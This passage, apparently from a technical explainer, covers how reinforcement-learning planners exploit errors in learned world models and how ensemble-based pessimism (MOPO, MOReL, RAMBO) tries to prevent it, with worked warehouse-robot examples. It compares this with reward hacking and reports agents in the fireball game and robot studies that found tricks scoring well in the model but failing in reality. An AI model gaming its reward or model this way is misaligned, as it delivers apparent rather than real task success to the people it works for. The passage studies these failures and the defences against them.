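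Suppose the robot makes two separate trips each morning, and each trip has a shortcut. The first shortcut is really worth 3 and the second 1. The world model estimates the first correctly but overestimates the second at 1.2. The robot can take each shortcut with any probability.

| Policy | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| First shortcut always, second 73% of the time | 3.73 | 3.88 |
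| First shortcut 90% of the time, second always | 3.70 | 3.90 |

The real warehouse favours the first policy in the table and the model favours the second.

The proof generalises this example. At any policy, there is a direction in which changing the action probabilities raises the value fastest. If this direction differs between the two models, some small change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. Small steps forwards and backwards along that change then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the directions match throughout the open set. Because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, the match then extends to all policies. The models would therefore rank all policies in the same order, which is a case the theorem excludes.

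The theorem still applies when we consider only the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or only the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

However, the theorem shows only that a reversal exists, and the reversal may not matter. In the shortcut example, both the model and the real warehouse rank "always take both shortcuts" first, so a planner that finds the model's best policy also finds the best real one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern. They also assume finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes a robot with continuous joint angles. Finally, the theorem directly covers only sets of policies that contain an open set. A neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than the problem has states can represent only a thin slice of all possible policies, and that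 slice contains no open set.

### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, the dynamics are right but the reward function is wrong, so a policy can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 by the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two transition models. They proved that it too is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open set, with the same exceptions.

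Their proof doesn't work for transition models. A policy's value is proportional to the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the value. But changing one transition probability affects which states the robot visits at every later step. Transition probabilities also can't be negative and must add up to 1, limits that don't apply to rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore needed the argument about polynomials, which covers both rewards and transitions.

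Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the true dynamics and inventing a reward for the states and actions that the policy with the higher value under the model visits more often than the better policy does. The reverse isn't always possible. If the reward depends only on the action and every policy ignores the state, the dynamics don't affect value, so errors in them can't mislead the planner, but a wrong reward still can.

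The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under a small technical condition, any reward function in this setting has an imperfect substitute that never reverses a ranking, although it may rate unequal policies as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that this guarantee does not extend to transition models. Their counterexample has one policy that collects the reward at every step whatever the dynamics, one that never collects it, and one that always falls in between. Every transition model ranks these three policies in the same order, so no imperfect substitute exists. This failure is harmless because a planner would rank the policies correctly under any model.

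The simulation lemma gives a more practical test for a short list of policies. If two policies' real values differ by more than twice the lemma's bound, the model must rank them correctly. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, a gap of more than 2 is enough. A world model is therefore more reliable for comparing five finished controllers than for planning that can adjust a policy continuously.

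### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if each prefers a different policy by more than ε. For this to happen, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. The simulation lemma rules this out if its bound is at most ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

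H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For rewards between 0 and 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. At an effective horizon of 11 steps or less, the highest possible value is 11 and no reversal can be larger than 1.

An example shows that the limit can't be higher in general. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step until it breaks down. It never breaks down in high gear and has a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step in low gear. The world model swaps the two gears, so its predicted chance of a breakdown is off by 1 percentage point for each. At an effective horizon of 11, high gear is really worth 11 and low gear 10, so a planner that relies on the model chooses low gear and loses exactly 1. At a horizon of 100, it loses 49.7 from the same error.

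Planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is about 4 steps at δ = 0.1, 11 at 0.01, 33 at 0.001 and 101 at 0.0001. The 240 logged attempts at the ramp gave an L1 radius of 0.20, which corresponds to δ = 0.1. Reducing δ to 0.01 would take about 24,000 attempts, and the theorem requires that accuracy at every state and action.

The limit is often higher than necessary for a particular pair of models. In two examples that Bhamidipaty and colleagues found by searching random three-state problems, the theorem's limits on reversals were 8.5 and 8.8, but the largest actual reversals were 4.35 and 0.66. The theorem also bounds the reversal for the worst pair of policies, which a planner may never compare.

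*Dream-MPC* (2026) provides some evidence that short horizons help in practice. Its planner uses a learned model to look a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again from the state it reached. The paper compares predicted and actual returns on only one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, where they differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning probably kept the planner from exploiting the model's errors.

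A drawback of a short horizon is that the planner gives distant rewards little weight. At an effective horizon of 11, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one, so a robot rewarded only at the end of a long delivery would have almost no incentive to start.

### From simulated fireballs to robot arms

The best-known example comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work on world models. They had an agent learn to dodge monsters' fireballs in a video game by practising entirely inside a learned model of the game, which they called a dream. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these tricks didn't work in the real game.

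A setting called temperature controlled how random the dream was. At a temperature of 0.1, which made the dream nearly deterministic, the agent survived for about 2,090 steps in the dream but only 190 in the real game, where it did slightly worse than an agent moving at random. At 1.15, it survived for about 920 steps in the dream and 1,090 in the real game. Randomness made the tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the dream too hard to learn from, and at 1.3 survival in the real game fell to about 750 steps.

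In the same year, Kurutach and co-authors wrote that policies exploit regions where the model has little data, and proposed an ensemble of models as the remedy. The problem also affected physical robots. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews a method in which robots learned to predict camera images and then searched for actions that led to a desired image. The robots could fold shorts and put an apple on a plate, but their performance was inconsistent because the planner could exploit errors in the model and the reward.

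Training inside world models is now an established approach, sometimes combined with real experience. Most versions of Dreamer, a well-known series of agents, alternate between practising in the model and collecting new experience, which exposes some of the model's errors. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. In robotics, Yin and colleagues report that earlier work mostly used world models to generate examples for a policy to imitate, because optimising a policy directly inside a video model was unstable. Imitation doesn't fully prevent a policy from learning to exploit model errors, because developers who keep only the successful simulated attempts also keep any that succeeded because of an error.

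Yin and colleagues did optimise policies directly, starting with policies trained on 5 to 10 demonstrations and improving them by trial and error inside the video model. They kept the original policy's network fixed and trained a small second network to choose the random input from which the first generates its actions. This probably limits exploitation, since the robot can only make movements that the original network can generate. The paper reports an improvement of up to 65 percent in real-world success rates, but in one place it says this is relative to the original policy and in another to a policy improved inside the baseline model.

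In several runs with baseline models, the policies learned to exploit false predictions by taking actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality. Many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies learned something useful as well as tricks for exploiting the model, and that the tricks did little harm because the states where they applied never occurred in reality. This is compatible with the formal results, since a policy that exploits the model can still be better than the one it started from. As in the fireball game, random predictions seemed to help, perhaps because they exposed the policy to more possible outcomes.

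Longer training sometimes reduced the benefit by lowering the real success rate even as the score in the model rose. This happened especially when a policy kept returning to a few states that the model overrated. In the main experiments, policies trained in the model built from demonstrations became unstable and ended with lower real success rates. The paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, and each saved policy was tested only 20 times, so a measured success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

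Yin and colleagues recommend keeping the policy close to the original one, or stopping when results in trials on the real robot stop improving. The warehouse owner can do only the first, because the logs are the only evidence available before the new policy is deployed.

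## How do ensembles turn disagreement into caution?

The warehouse owner could estimate how wrong the model may be at each state and action, and be cautious only where the estimate is high. This would allow improvements where the model is accurate, which keeping the new policy close to the old controller everywhere would rule out. An ensemble gives such an estimate with little computation. If several models of the same warehouse make different predictions, at most one can be exactly right.

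### Training several models on one log

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Each of its networks takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number that describes the next state. If the log shows that the number was actually y, the network's loss on that transition is

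(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors, more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The second term penalises large variances, so the network can't minimise the loss by always predicting a huge one. If the squared error at some state and action averages e², the loss is lowest at σ² = e², so the predicted variance comes to match the noise in the data.

PETS trains five such networks, each on its own resample of the log. A resample draws as many transitions as the log contains, with replacement, so it repeats some and leaves out about 37 percent. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four networks on the same data, but each starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains seven networks and keeps the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.

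Members tend to agree where data are plentiful because they are all fitted to much the same evidence. In the log with 240 loaded attempts at the ramp, 48 ended with lost crates. If each member just estimated the loss rate from its own resample, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. With 3 losses in 15 attempts, the standard deviation would be 10.3 points. The disagreement shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of attempts, as does the radius of an uncertainty set built from counts.

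If the log contains no loaded attempts, the loss has no term for them. Each network's prediction for a loaded attempt then depends on its initial weights and on how it extrapolates from nearby data, and these usually differ between members. The variance each network predicts is much less informative here because, as Chua and colleagues warn, it takes arbitrary values far from the data.

In *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026), the total variance of a prediction is the sum of two parts. The variance of the ensemble members' means measures their disagreement, and the average of the variances they each predict measures the randomness of the environment.

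### Five predictions for two actions

Suppose five ensemble members each predict the returns of two actions, X and Y. A planner can combine their predictions in several ways (standard deviations, or SDs, are calculated with a divisor of five).

| Action | Members' predictions | Mean | Worst member | SD | Mean − 0.5 SD | Mean − 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.63 | 9.68 | 9.37 |
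| Y | 14, 15, 6, 13, 12 | 12 | 6 | 3.16 | 10.42 | 8.84 |

Y has the better mean across the ensemble, but X has the better worst-member prediction. A planner that subtracts λ standard deviations from the mean chooses Y at λ = 0.5 and X at λ = 1, switching at about λ = 0.79. Most of the disagreement about Y comes from the third member. Choosing X saves the robot from a bad outcome if that member is right, but gives up between 2 and 5 if one of the others is right. The spread doesn't show which member is right.

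### A random member or the worst member

At each step, PETS simulates many sequences of actions and scores each one by its average reward over a large number of particles, which are copies of the robot that start from its current state. It applies the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the state the robot reaches. One version of PETS assigns each particle to a randomly chosen ensemble member at every simulated step, while another keeps each particle with the same member throughout. ME-TRPO, which Kurutach and co-authors proposed in the same year, also switches members at random, but it trains a policy instead of searching for actions.

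Averaging dilutes an error that only one member makes. Suppose one member predicts that driving through a shelf is worth 50 and the other four correctly predict −20. The average is −6, so the robot stays in the aisles, which are worth 1, whereas minimax regret could be misled by a single bad model. But if the mistaken member predicted 200, the average would be 24 and the robot would hit the shelf. Averaging doesn't penalise disagreement, so it suits an agent like the one in PETS, which keeps collecting experience and can correct its mistakes.

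A planner can instead treat the ensemble as an uncertainty set and apply the maximin rule. It then has to simulate each policy in every member and score it by the lowest value.

Under both rules, the value of a route can depend on whether the member can change during a rollout. In the ramp example, one model had the load at the back of the cart and the other had it at the front, and the route over the ramp was worth 0.54 under each. The value is still 0.54 if the planner picks one member at random and keeps it, or if it uses the member that gives the lowest value over the whole route. Picking a random member at each step gives a 25 percent chance of slipping on the climb and the same chance on the descent, so the value is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. Picking the worst member at each step gives 0.36, the same overly pessimistic value that a rectangular set produced. Chua and colleagues note that keeping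 one member reflects the assumption that the real dynamics don't change over time.

### A penalty for uncertainty

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that state and action. The method trains a policy on short rollouts that begin at logged states, with a randomly chosen member predicting each step. On the standard benchmarks, Yu and colleagues used rollouts of one or five steps.

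The penalty comes from a lower bound on the policy's real value. Take a policy π and let V(s) be its real value from state s. The model's error at one step, measured in value, is

G(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ P*(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Now imagine that the robot runs inside the model for j steps and then continues in the real warehouse. Call the value of this mixed run W_j. W₀ is the real value V(π, P*), and as j grows, W_j approaches the simulated value V(π, P̂). Going from W_j to W_(j+1) replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the value by the average of γ^(j+1) G(s_j, a_j). Adding up all these changes gives

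V(π, P̂) − V(π, P*) = E[γG(s₀, a₀) + γ²G(s₁, a₁) + …]

where the average is over rollouts in the model. Moving the errors to the other side shows that the real value is the simulated value of a policy whose reward at each step is r − γG:

V(π, P*) = E[Σ γᵗ (r(s_t, a_t) − γG(s_t, a_t))]

This equation is exact, but the planner can't calculate G because it depends on the real dynamics and on the policy's real value. If every reward is between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and the effective horizon h. Let δ(s, a) be the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Then G can't exceed hδ(s, a) in size, and so

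V(π, P*) ≥ E[Σ γᵗ (r(s_t, a_t) − γhδ(s_t, a_t))]

Finally, suppose that u(s, a) is at least δ(s, a) at every state and action. Replacing δ with u can then only lower the right-hand side, which becomes the value of π under MOPO's penalised reward with λ = γh. The planner can compute this value, and the policy will earn at least that much in the real warehouse.

The simulation lemma's bound depends on the model's largest error anywhere, while this bound depends only on the errors at states and actions that the policy reaches in the model. A policy that stays in well-logged aisles therefore has a small penalty even if the model is very inaccurate on the ramp.

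The bound also limits how much worse MOPO's policy can be than any other policy. Yu and colleagues prove that its true return is at least the other policy's true return minus twice the other policy's total penalty in the model. If the old controller has a true return of 50 and a total penalty of 3, the new policy's true return is at least 44.

### Where the proof gives way to a rule of thumb

The proof assumes that u(s, a) is never smaller than the model's true error. Yu and colleagues have no way to compute such a bound for a neural network, so they replace it with the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees".

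The replacement is a predicted standard deviation, which doesn't strictly measure disagreement. If all five members correctly predict that the next state is very random, MOPO applies a large penalty even though the model has no error. Yu and colleagues also tested a penalty based on true disagreement, the largest distance between one member's mean prediction and the average of all of them. The two penalties performed about equally well on two standard tasks, and the predicted standard deviation did better on two tasks that required new behaviour. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later work by Lu and co-authors tried several other ensemble measures as penalties. None of these measures satisfies the assumption in the proof, because the members' predictions can all be close to one another and far from the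 truth.

The theoretical value of λ isn't much use either. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a model that misplaces 1 percent of the probability is penalized 0.99 at every step, which cancels almost all of the highest possible reward. In practice the user chooses λ. Yu and colleagues mostly tried values of 1 and 5 and reported the better result, which they could do because their tasks were simulations. The warehouse owner would have to choose without seeing how the policy performs.

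### Halting where the models disagree

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, the robot moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step, forever. If κ is the largest possible reward, entering HALT is as bad as the worst outcome in the real environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method for constraining a learned model in this way.

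In the theory, a pair counts as known only if the planner can guarantee that δ(s, a) is at most some small α. Kidambi and colleagues then prove a lower bound on real value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the planner knows the distribution of starting states, the bound is

V(π, P*) ≥ value with HALT − 2γh²α

At an effective horizon of 100 steps and α = 0.01, the last term is 198. All values lie between −100 and 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. At α = 0.0001, the last term falls to about 2.

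The implementation again uses disagreement in place of the guarantee. It computes the largest distance between any two members' predictions,

disc(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

and treats the pair as unknown if this exceeds a threshold that the user sets. For the same reason as with MOPO, the bound doesn't cover this version.

MOPO and MOReL can treat a brief risk differently. Suppose a delivery worth 10 requires two uncertain steps on the ramp, each with a penalty of 1.5. Under MOPO, the ramp is worth 7 and the aisles only 1, so the robot takes the ramp. Under MOReL, the rollout ends at the first uncertain step, so the robot takes the aisles. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage of the penalty, since it lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states. But if the ramp is dangerous, ending the rollout is the better choice.

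A simpler version of halting cuts the rollout short. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending a rollout in an unreliable region is equivalent to sending the robot to a MOReL-style absorbing state where every reward is zero. Ending the rollout penalizes the policy only if continuing would have earned positive rewards. If the robot loses 1 point at every step until it delivers its crates, a 60-step delivery has a value of about −45 at γ = 0.99. A rollout that ends after five steps because the members disagree has a value of about −5. The planner would then favor unfamiliar states unless the designer adds a penalty for ending early.

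### Giving uncertain predictions less weight

Aghabozorgi and colleagues keep the uncertain steps but let them influence training less. If σ(s, a) is the standard deviation of all the predictions for a step, including those due to randomness, the step has a weight of

w(s, a) = 1/(σ(s, a) + 1)

A step with a standard deviation of 0 has a weight of 1, and one with a standard deviation of 3 has a weight of 0.25. Real experience always has a weight of 1.

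This makes training more stable but doesn't make the value estimates pessimistic. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that any positive weights leave the target values unchanged. If the model is the only source of information about loaded carts on the ramp, weighting all its predictions there by 0.25 still leads to the same estimate, perhaps more slowly. Their agent can correct that estimate with new experience, but an offline planner can't, so it needs a method that lowers the value itself.

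### Retraining the model as an adversary

Pessimism doesn't have to rely on ensemble disagreement. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses the learned model as an adversary that lowers the policy's value. The uncertainty set contains every transition model whose predictions are close to the original model's on the logged data, meaning that the squared total variation distance between them, averaged over that data, is no larger than a fixed limit. The set doesn't restrict predictions for state-action pairs that never occur in the data.

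The algorithm first trains an ensemble in the ordinary way. It then repeats three steps:

1. Generate short rollouts from logged states with the current policy and model.
2. Update the policy to increase its value.
3. Update the model to reduce λV(π, P̂) minus the average log-likelihood of the logged transitions.

In the third step, the algorithm compares each simulated outcome with the average value of the action that produced it. If a loaded cart crosses the ramp and this outcome is better than average, the update makes it less likely in the model. The likelihood term penalizes changes that would worsen predictions of logged transitions. Where there are no such transitions, the model can become more pessimistic. However, a neural network can't always change its predictions for loaded carts without also changing those for empty ones.

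This resembles Hansen and Sargent's penalty on an adversary, except that the penalty applies only to distortions of the logged data. Rigter and colleagues cite a proof that the uncertainty set contains the real dynamics with high probability if the planner's initial set of models includes the true one. The maximin guarantee then applies to the worst value over the uncertainty set. The practical algorithm only approximates this worst case, because it uses a fixed λ instead of a strict limit and takes small alternating steps that may not find the worst model.

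### Which devices people use in 2026

Researchers still use most of the techniques from the original methods, which date from 2018 to 2022. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses MOPO with the largest predicted standard deviation as its penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined a MOPO-style penalty with PPO, a common algorithm for training policies, and applied the combination to real robots.

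PETS is also still used as a test bed. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared ways of training a five-member ensemble by measuring how well PETS planned with it. Cutting rollouts short is common too. The 2026 work on energy-based models does this, Herremans and colleagues did it as a safeguard on a robot arm, and Aghabozorgi and colleagues describe a 2025 method called Infoprop that stops a rollout when a measure of accumulated error becomes too large. Ni and colleagues, however, trained their agent for the best average result over the ensemble's members, without adding pessimism.

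### A penalty as a softened worst case

Subtracting a standard deviation is closely related to taking the worst case. Suppose an adversary can change the weights that the planner gives to its N members, which all start at 1/N. If the new weights are q₁, q₂ and so on, limit the change by requiring

N × Σ (qᵢ − 1/N)² ≤ λ²

The lowest weighted average the adversary can produce is the mean minus λ standard deviations, provided this requires no negative weights.

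For action Y at λ = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the third member, which predicted 6, from 20 percent to 58 percent. It lowers the weight of the second member, which predicted 15, to 1 percent. The weighted average is then 8.84, as in the table. At λ = 0.5, the third member's weight is only 39 percent. Giving that member all the weight would produce the worst case of 6.

The match fails for Y when λ exceeds about 1.05, because the formula would then require a negative weight for the second member. At λ = 2, Y's penalised value is 5.68, lower than any member's prediction, so a strong penalty can be more cautious than maximin. Hansen and Sargent's relative-entropy penalty avoids this because its value never falls below the worst member's prediction. Applied to these ten predictions, it changes the choice from Y to X when the penalty parameter θ falls to about 3.

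MOPO applies its penalty at each step instead of to the final return, so its adversary resembles the one in a rectangular set. With the theoretical λ, the penalised value is a lower bound on the value under every model whose next-state distribution lies within u(s, a) of the learned one, but it can be far below the lowest of those values. At the foot of the ramp, an adversary that could move 0.1 of the probability reduced the expected value from 6.5 to 5.5, because the best and worst outcomes differed by 10. If values elsewhere in the warehouse reached 100, MOPO's theoretical penalty for the same error would be 0.1 × 100 = 10 before discounting, and the ramp's value would fall to −3.5.

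### What the spread of an ensemble can't promise

Unlike a set built from counts, an ensemble has no stated probability of containing the true model. Its members are only guesses, so a threshold or a value of λ doesn't correspond to any known rate of failure.

Even under a generous assumption, five members give weak protection against overestimating an action's return. Suppose the true return behaves like a sixth draw from the process that produced the five predictions. Each of the six numbers is then equally likely to be the lowest, so the true return falls below every prediction one time in six. Reducing this to 5 percent would take 19 members. Real ensembles don't satisfy the assumption, because the members share a log and usually an architecture, while the true return comes from the warehouse itself. The planner also searches for actions whose lowest prediction is high, which makes overestimates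 more likely among the actions it chooses.

The difference from counts is clearest in small samples. Suppose the log contains 15 loaded attempts at the ramp, of which 12 reached the top, 3 stalled and none lost their crates. With the earlier values of 10, 5 and 0 for these outcomes, the estimated value is 9. If each member estimates the probabilities from its own resample, the members differ slightly on how often the cart stalls, and subtracting one standard deviation lowers the estimate to about 8.5. But no resample can contain an outcome that isn't in the log, so every member estimates the probability of losing crates as zero.

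The count-based set has an L1 radius of 0.80 at 95 percent confidence. It allows a 40 percent chance of losing the crates, which gives a worst-case value of 5. That may be too pessimistic, but a substantial risk is still consistent with the log. If the true chance of losing the crates were 15 percent, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of 15 attempts in a row without a loss. With stalls as common as in the log, the ramp would then be worth 7.5, below the ensemble's cautious estimate of 8.5.

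## Does caution based on disagreement stop exploitation, and what does it cost?

An ensemble can't guarantee that a policy is safe from the model's errors, but it might prevent most exploitation in practice. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots. The "real" environment is a physics simulator, and the world model is a network trained on data from it, so researchers can check the model's predictions against the simulator.

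### Results with and without the caution

The most direct evidence comes from removing the caution and leaving everything else unchanged. Herremans and colleagues did this on a simulated arm, where their robust planner beat the original policy only if it cut rollouts short when the ensemble disagreed. This comparison covers only one task, and the agent had collected its own training data by trial and error, so its model was probably fairly accurate near the states it usually visited. The problem is harder for a robot that learns from another controller's logs.

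Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, added a filter to the DreamerV3 agent. Five small networks each predict the next observation in encoded form. The filter flags a simulated state if the networks' disagreement is more than two standard deviations above what is usual for that step of a rollout, and it discards the rollout if it flags at least a quarter of the states. Comparing disagreement at the same step matters because it normally grows as a rollout gets longer. A single threshold based on all the steps pooled together gave worse results.

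On a simulated highway, the filter alone improved on ordinary DreamerV3. Combining it with a bonus for exploring uncertain situations raised the average reward from 375 to 476 over five training runs. Total crash intensity also rose, but the cars drove further, and crash intensity per metre was about the same. Again, this agent kept collecting experience that could correct its model.

Many researchers use D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, for offline learning. Its scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100, though a policy can exceed 100. Ni and colleagues list average scores on 12 of its datasets, which cover running, hopping and walking. MOPO scored 70.3, and two later methods with penalties, MOBILE and VIPO, scored 80.0 and 83.6. CQL, a well-known cautious method that uses no world model, scored 61.6.

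These averages don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the methods differ in other ways. Researchers also commonly tune each method by running its policies in the real environment. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the settings matter a great deal. Using one better-chosen setting for every task improved on an earlier, tuned method by 43 percent.

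### Does disagreement track the model's errors?

Penalties and cut-offs rely on the members disagreeing more where the model is more wrong. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes this common assumption, citing earlier work in which uncertainty correlated strongly with error away from the data. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which disagreement stays above zero away from the data. This is weaker than tracking the error, because disagreement can be positive everywhere and still be smallest where the model is most wrong.

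Lu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which is 1 if both rank the predictions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They trained ensembles on one log and tested them on logs from other controllers on the same robot. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of all the ensemble's predictions, which includes the randomness that each member predicts as well as the disagreement between members.

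They then tried a harder test, closer to what a planner does. They trained policies inside the models without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed each simulated step in the real environment to find the true next state. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the correlation fell from 0.82 on other controllers' logs to 0.61 on the exploitative policies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 0.79 in both tests.

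The correlations for the penalties used by MOPO and MOReL also fell on HalfCheetah, from 0.78 and 0.79 to 0.58. Two measures that compare the members' full probability distributions had correlations close to zero on that robot. Lu and colleagues also found that a good penalty can be low far from the logged data, because it tracks the model's errors more closely than it tracks distance from the data. This is useful if the model generalises well, since the planner can then use states that the old controller never reached.

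In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) ran a similar test on models that predict encoded camera images of a running robot. The ensemble had five predictors that shared one image encoder. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, which kept the robot near familiar situations, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a follow-up, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the actions became less familiar.

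The table shows the chance of missing a large error for each of these correlations. The last column is calculated rather than measured, and assumes that disagreement and error are jointly normal after rescaling.

| Test | Rank correlation | Share of the largest tenth of errors with below-median disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, HalfCheetah, other controllers' logs | 0.82 | 1% |
| Lu and colleagues, HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | 0.61 | 9% |
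| Lu and colleagues, Hopper, both tests | 0.79 | 2% |
| Vakalis, trained policy's actions | 0.68 | 6% |
| Vakalis, random actions | 0.03 | 48% |

A fall from 0.82 to 0.61 makes a large error about nine times as likely to have below-median disagreement. Searching for high penalized values would probably make these low-disagreement errors more common.

Combining disagreement with distance from the training data doesn't always rank errors better than disagreement alone. In Vakalis's original ensemble, an equal mix of the two ranked errors slightly better. In two other kinds of model, the same mix ranked them slightly worse, lowering the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. Vakalis therefore recommends disagreement as the default and advises developers to test any added measure on the model they plan to use. The study covers predictions five steps ahead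 on one running task and doesn't measure whether better rankings lead to better policies.

Disagreement can also be misleading over long rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied recurrent state-space models, the type of world model that Dreamer uses. Over a long rollout, the simulated states tended to drift towards regions where the ensemble agreed. Each step could look reliable even though the rollout as a whole had departed from what the real robot would do. In tasks with frequent rewards, these regions also seemed to coincide with high predicted rewards, which may lead the model to overestimate reward. Penalising disagreement would not steer a planner away from them.

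### The right order but the wrong size

A cut-off works if disagreement only ranks errors in roughly the right order. For a penalty, disagreement must also be the right size, or the planner will subtract too little. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on a world model of a four-legged robot. The model came from the 2025 work that combined a MOPO-style penalty with PPO, and Singh used both the released version and models rebuilt from the published description.

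On ten 20-second recordings, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error over rollouts of up to 100 steps. Disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps simulated did, so the correlation isn't just a consequence of disagreement and error both growing over time.

In 100-step rollouts of the released model, the ensemble's disagreement was much too small relative to the model's errors. If the errors were normally distributed and the ensemble's standard deviation were accurate, 68 percent of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation, but only 4.6 percent were. Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 31 to reach 68 percent.

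Part of the problem is that the model's five members share a recurrent network, or trunk, and differ only in a small output network, or head. About 89 percent of each member's parameters are therefore common to all five. If the trunk discards information about how the robot's weight is shifting, none of the heads can recover it, and their disagreement can't reflect the resulting uncertainty.

Singh compared this design with separately trained models on recordings held out from training. Using separate models reduced the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of about 1.8, but disagreement was still too small relative to the errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw the data in different orders.

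The released code also hides disagreement when it tests long rollouts. At each step it averages the five members' predictions and gives every member that average as the next starting state. Suppose a cart drifts 1 centimetre to the right at every step, and an ensemble has two members, one that predicts this drift correctly and one that predicts 1 centimetre to the left. If each member continues from its own predictions, they are 200 centimetres apart after 100 steps. If both continue from their average, the simulated cart never moves. The members are then only 2 centimetres apart at step 100, while the average is wrong by 100 centimetres.

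When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6 to 33 percent, still about half of what it should be. The 2026 work on offline meta-reinforcement learning also rolls out the members' average while recording their variance, though its rollouts are short.

However, a MOPO-style penalty is meant to cover the error at each step, not the error accumulated since the rollout began, so the growing gap doesn't by itself show that the penalty is wrong. The single-step gap is more relevant, and there the released model's disagreement was already too small by a factor of 6.6. The user could correct a constant factor by raising λ, but they would have to check the errors to know how much to raise it.

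MOPO's usual penalty, the standard deviation that each network predicts, would have been almost useless for this model. The code trains each network by drawing a random prediction from its output distribution and squaring the error. If the network predicts a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the true value is y, the average loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

This loss is lowest when σ is zero, no matter how large the error in μ is. The PETS loss avoids this by dividing the squared error by σ². In the released model, the predicted standard deviations were about 1,800 times smaller than the errors, but the penalty uses only the disagreement between the members' means, not these standard deviations.

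Rescaling the disagreement separately for each rollout length brought coverage close to 68 percent on the released model's recordings. Very large errors were still too common, and the rescaling gave mixed results on episodes that a model hadn't seen. Singh's tests cover one robot, one gait and one dataset, and nobody knows which recordings the released model was trained on. Singh also didn't train a policy or test the rollouts that the released code uses to train policies, which follow a single member instead of the average, so it's unknown how much performance a policy would lose.

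### Failure with a perfect model

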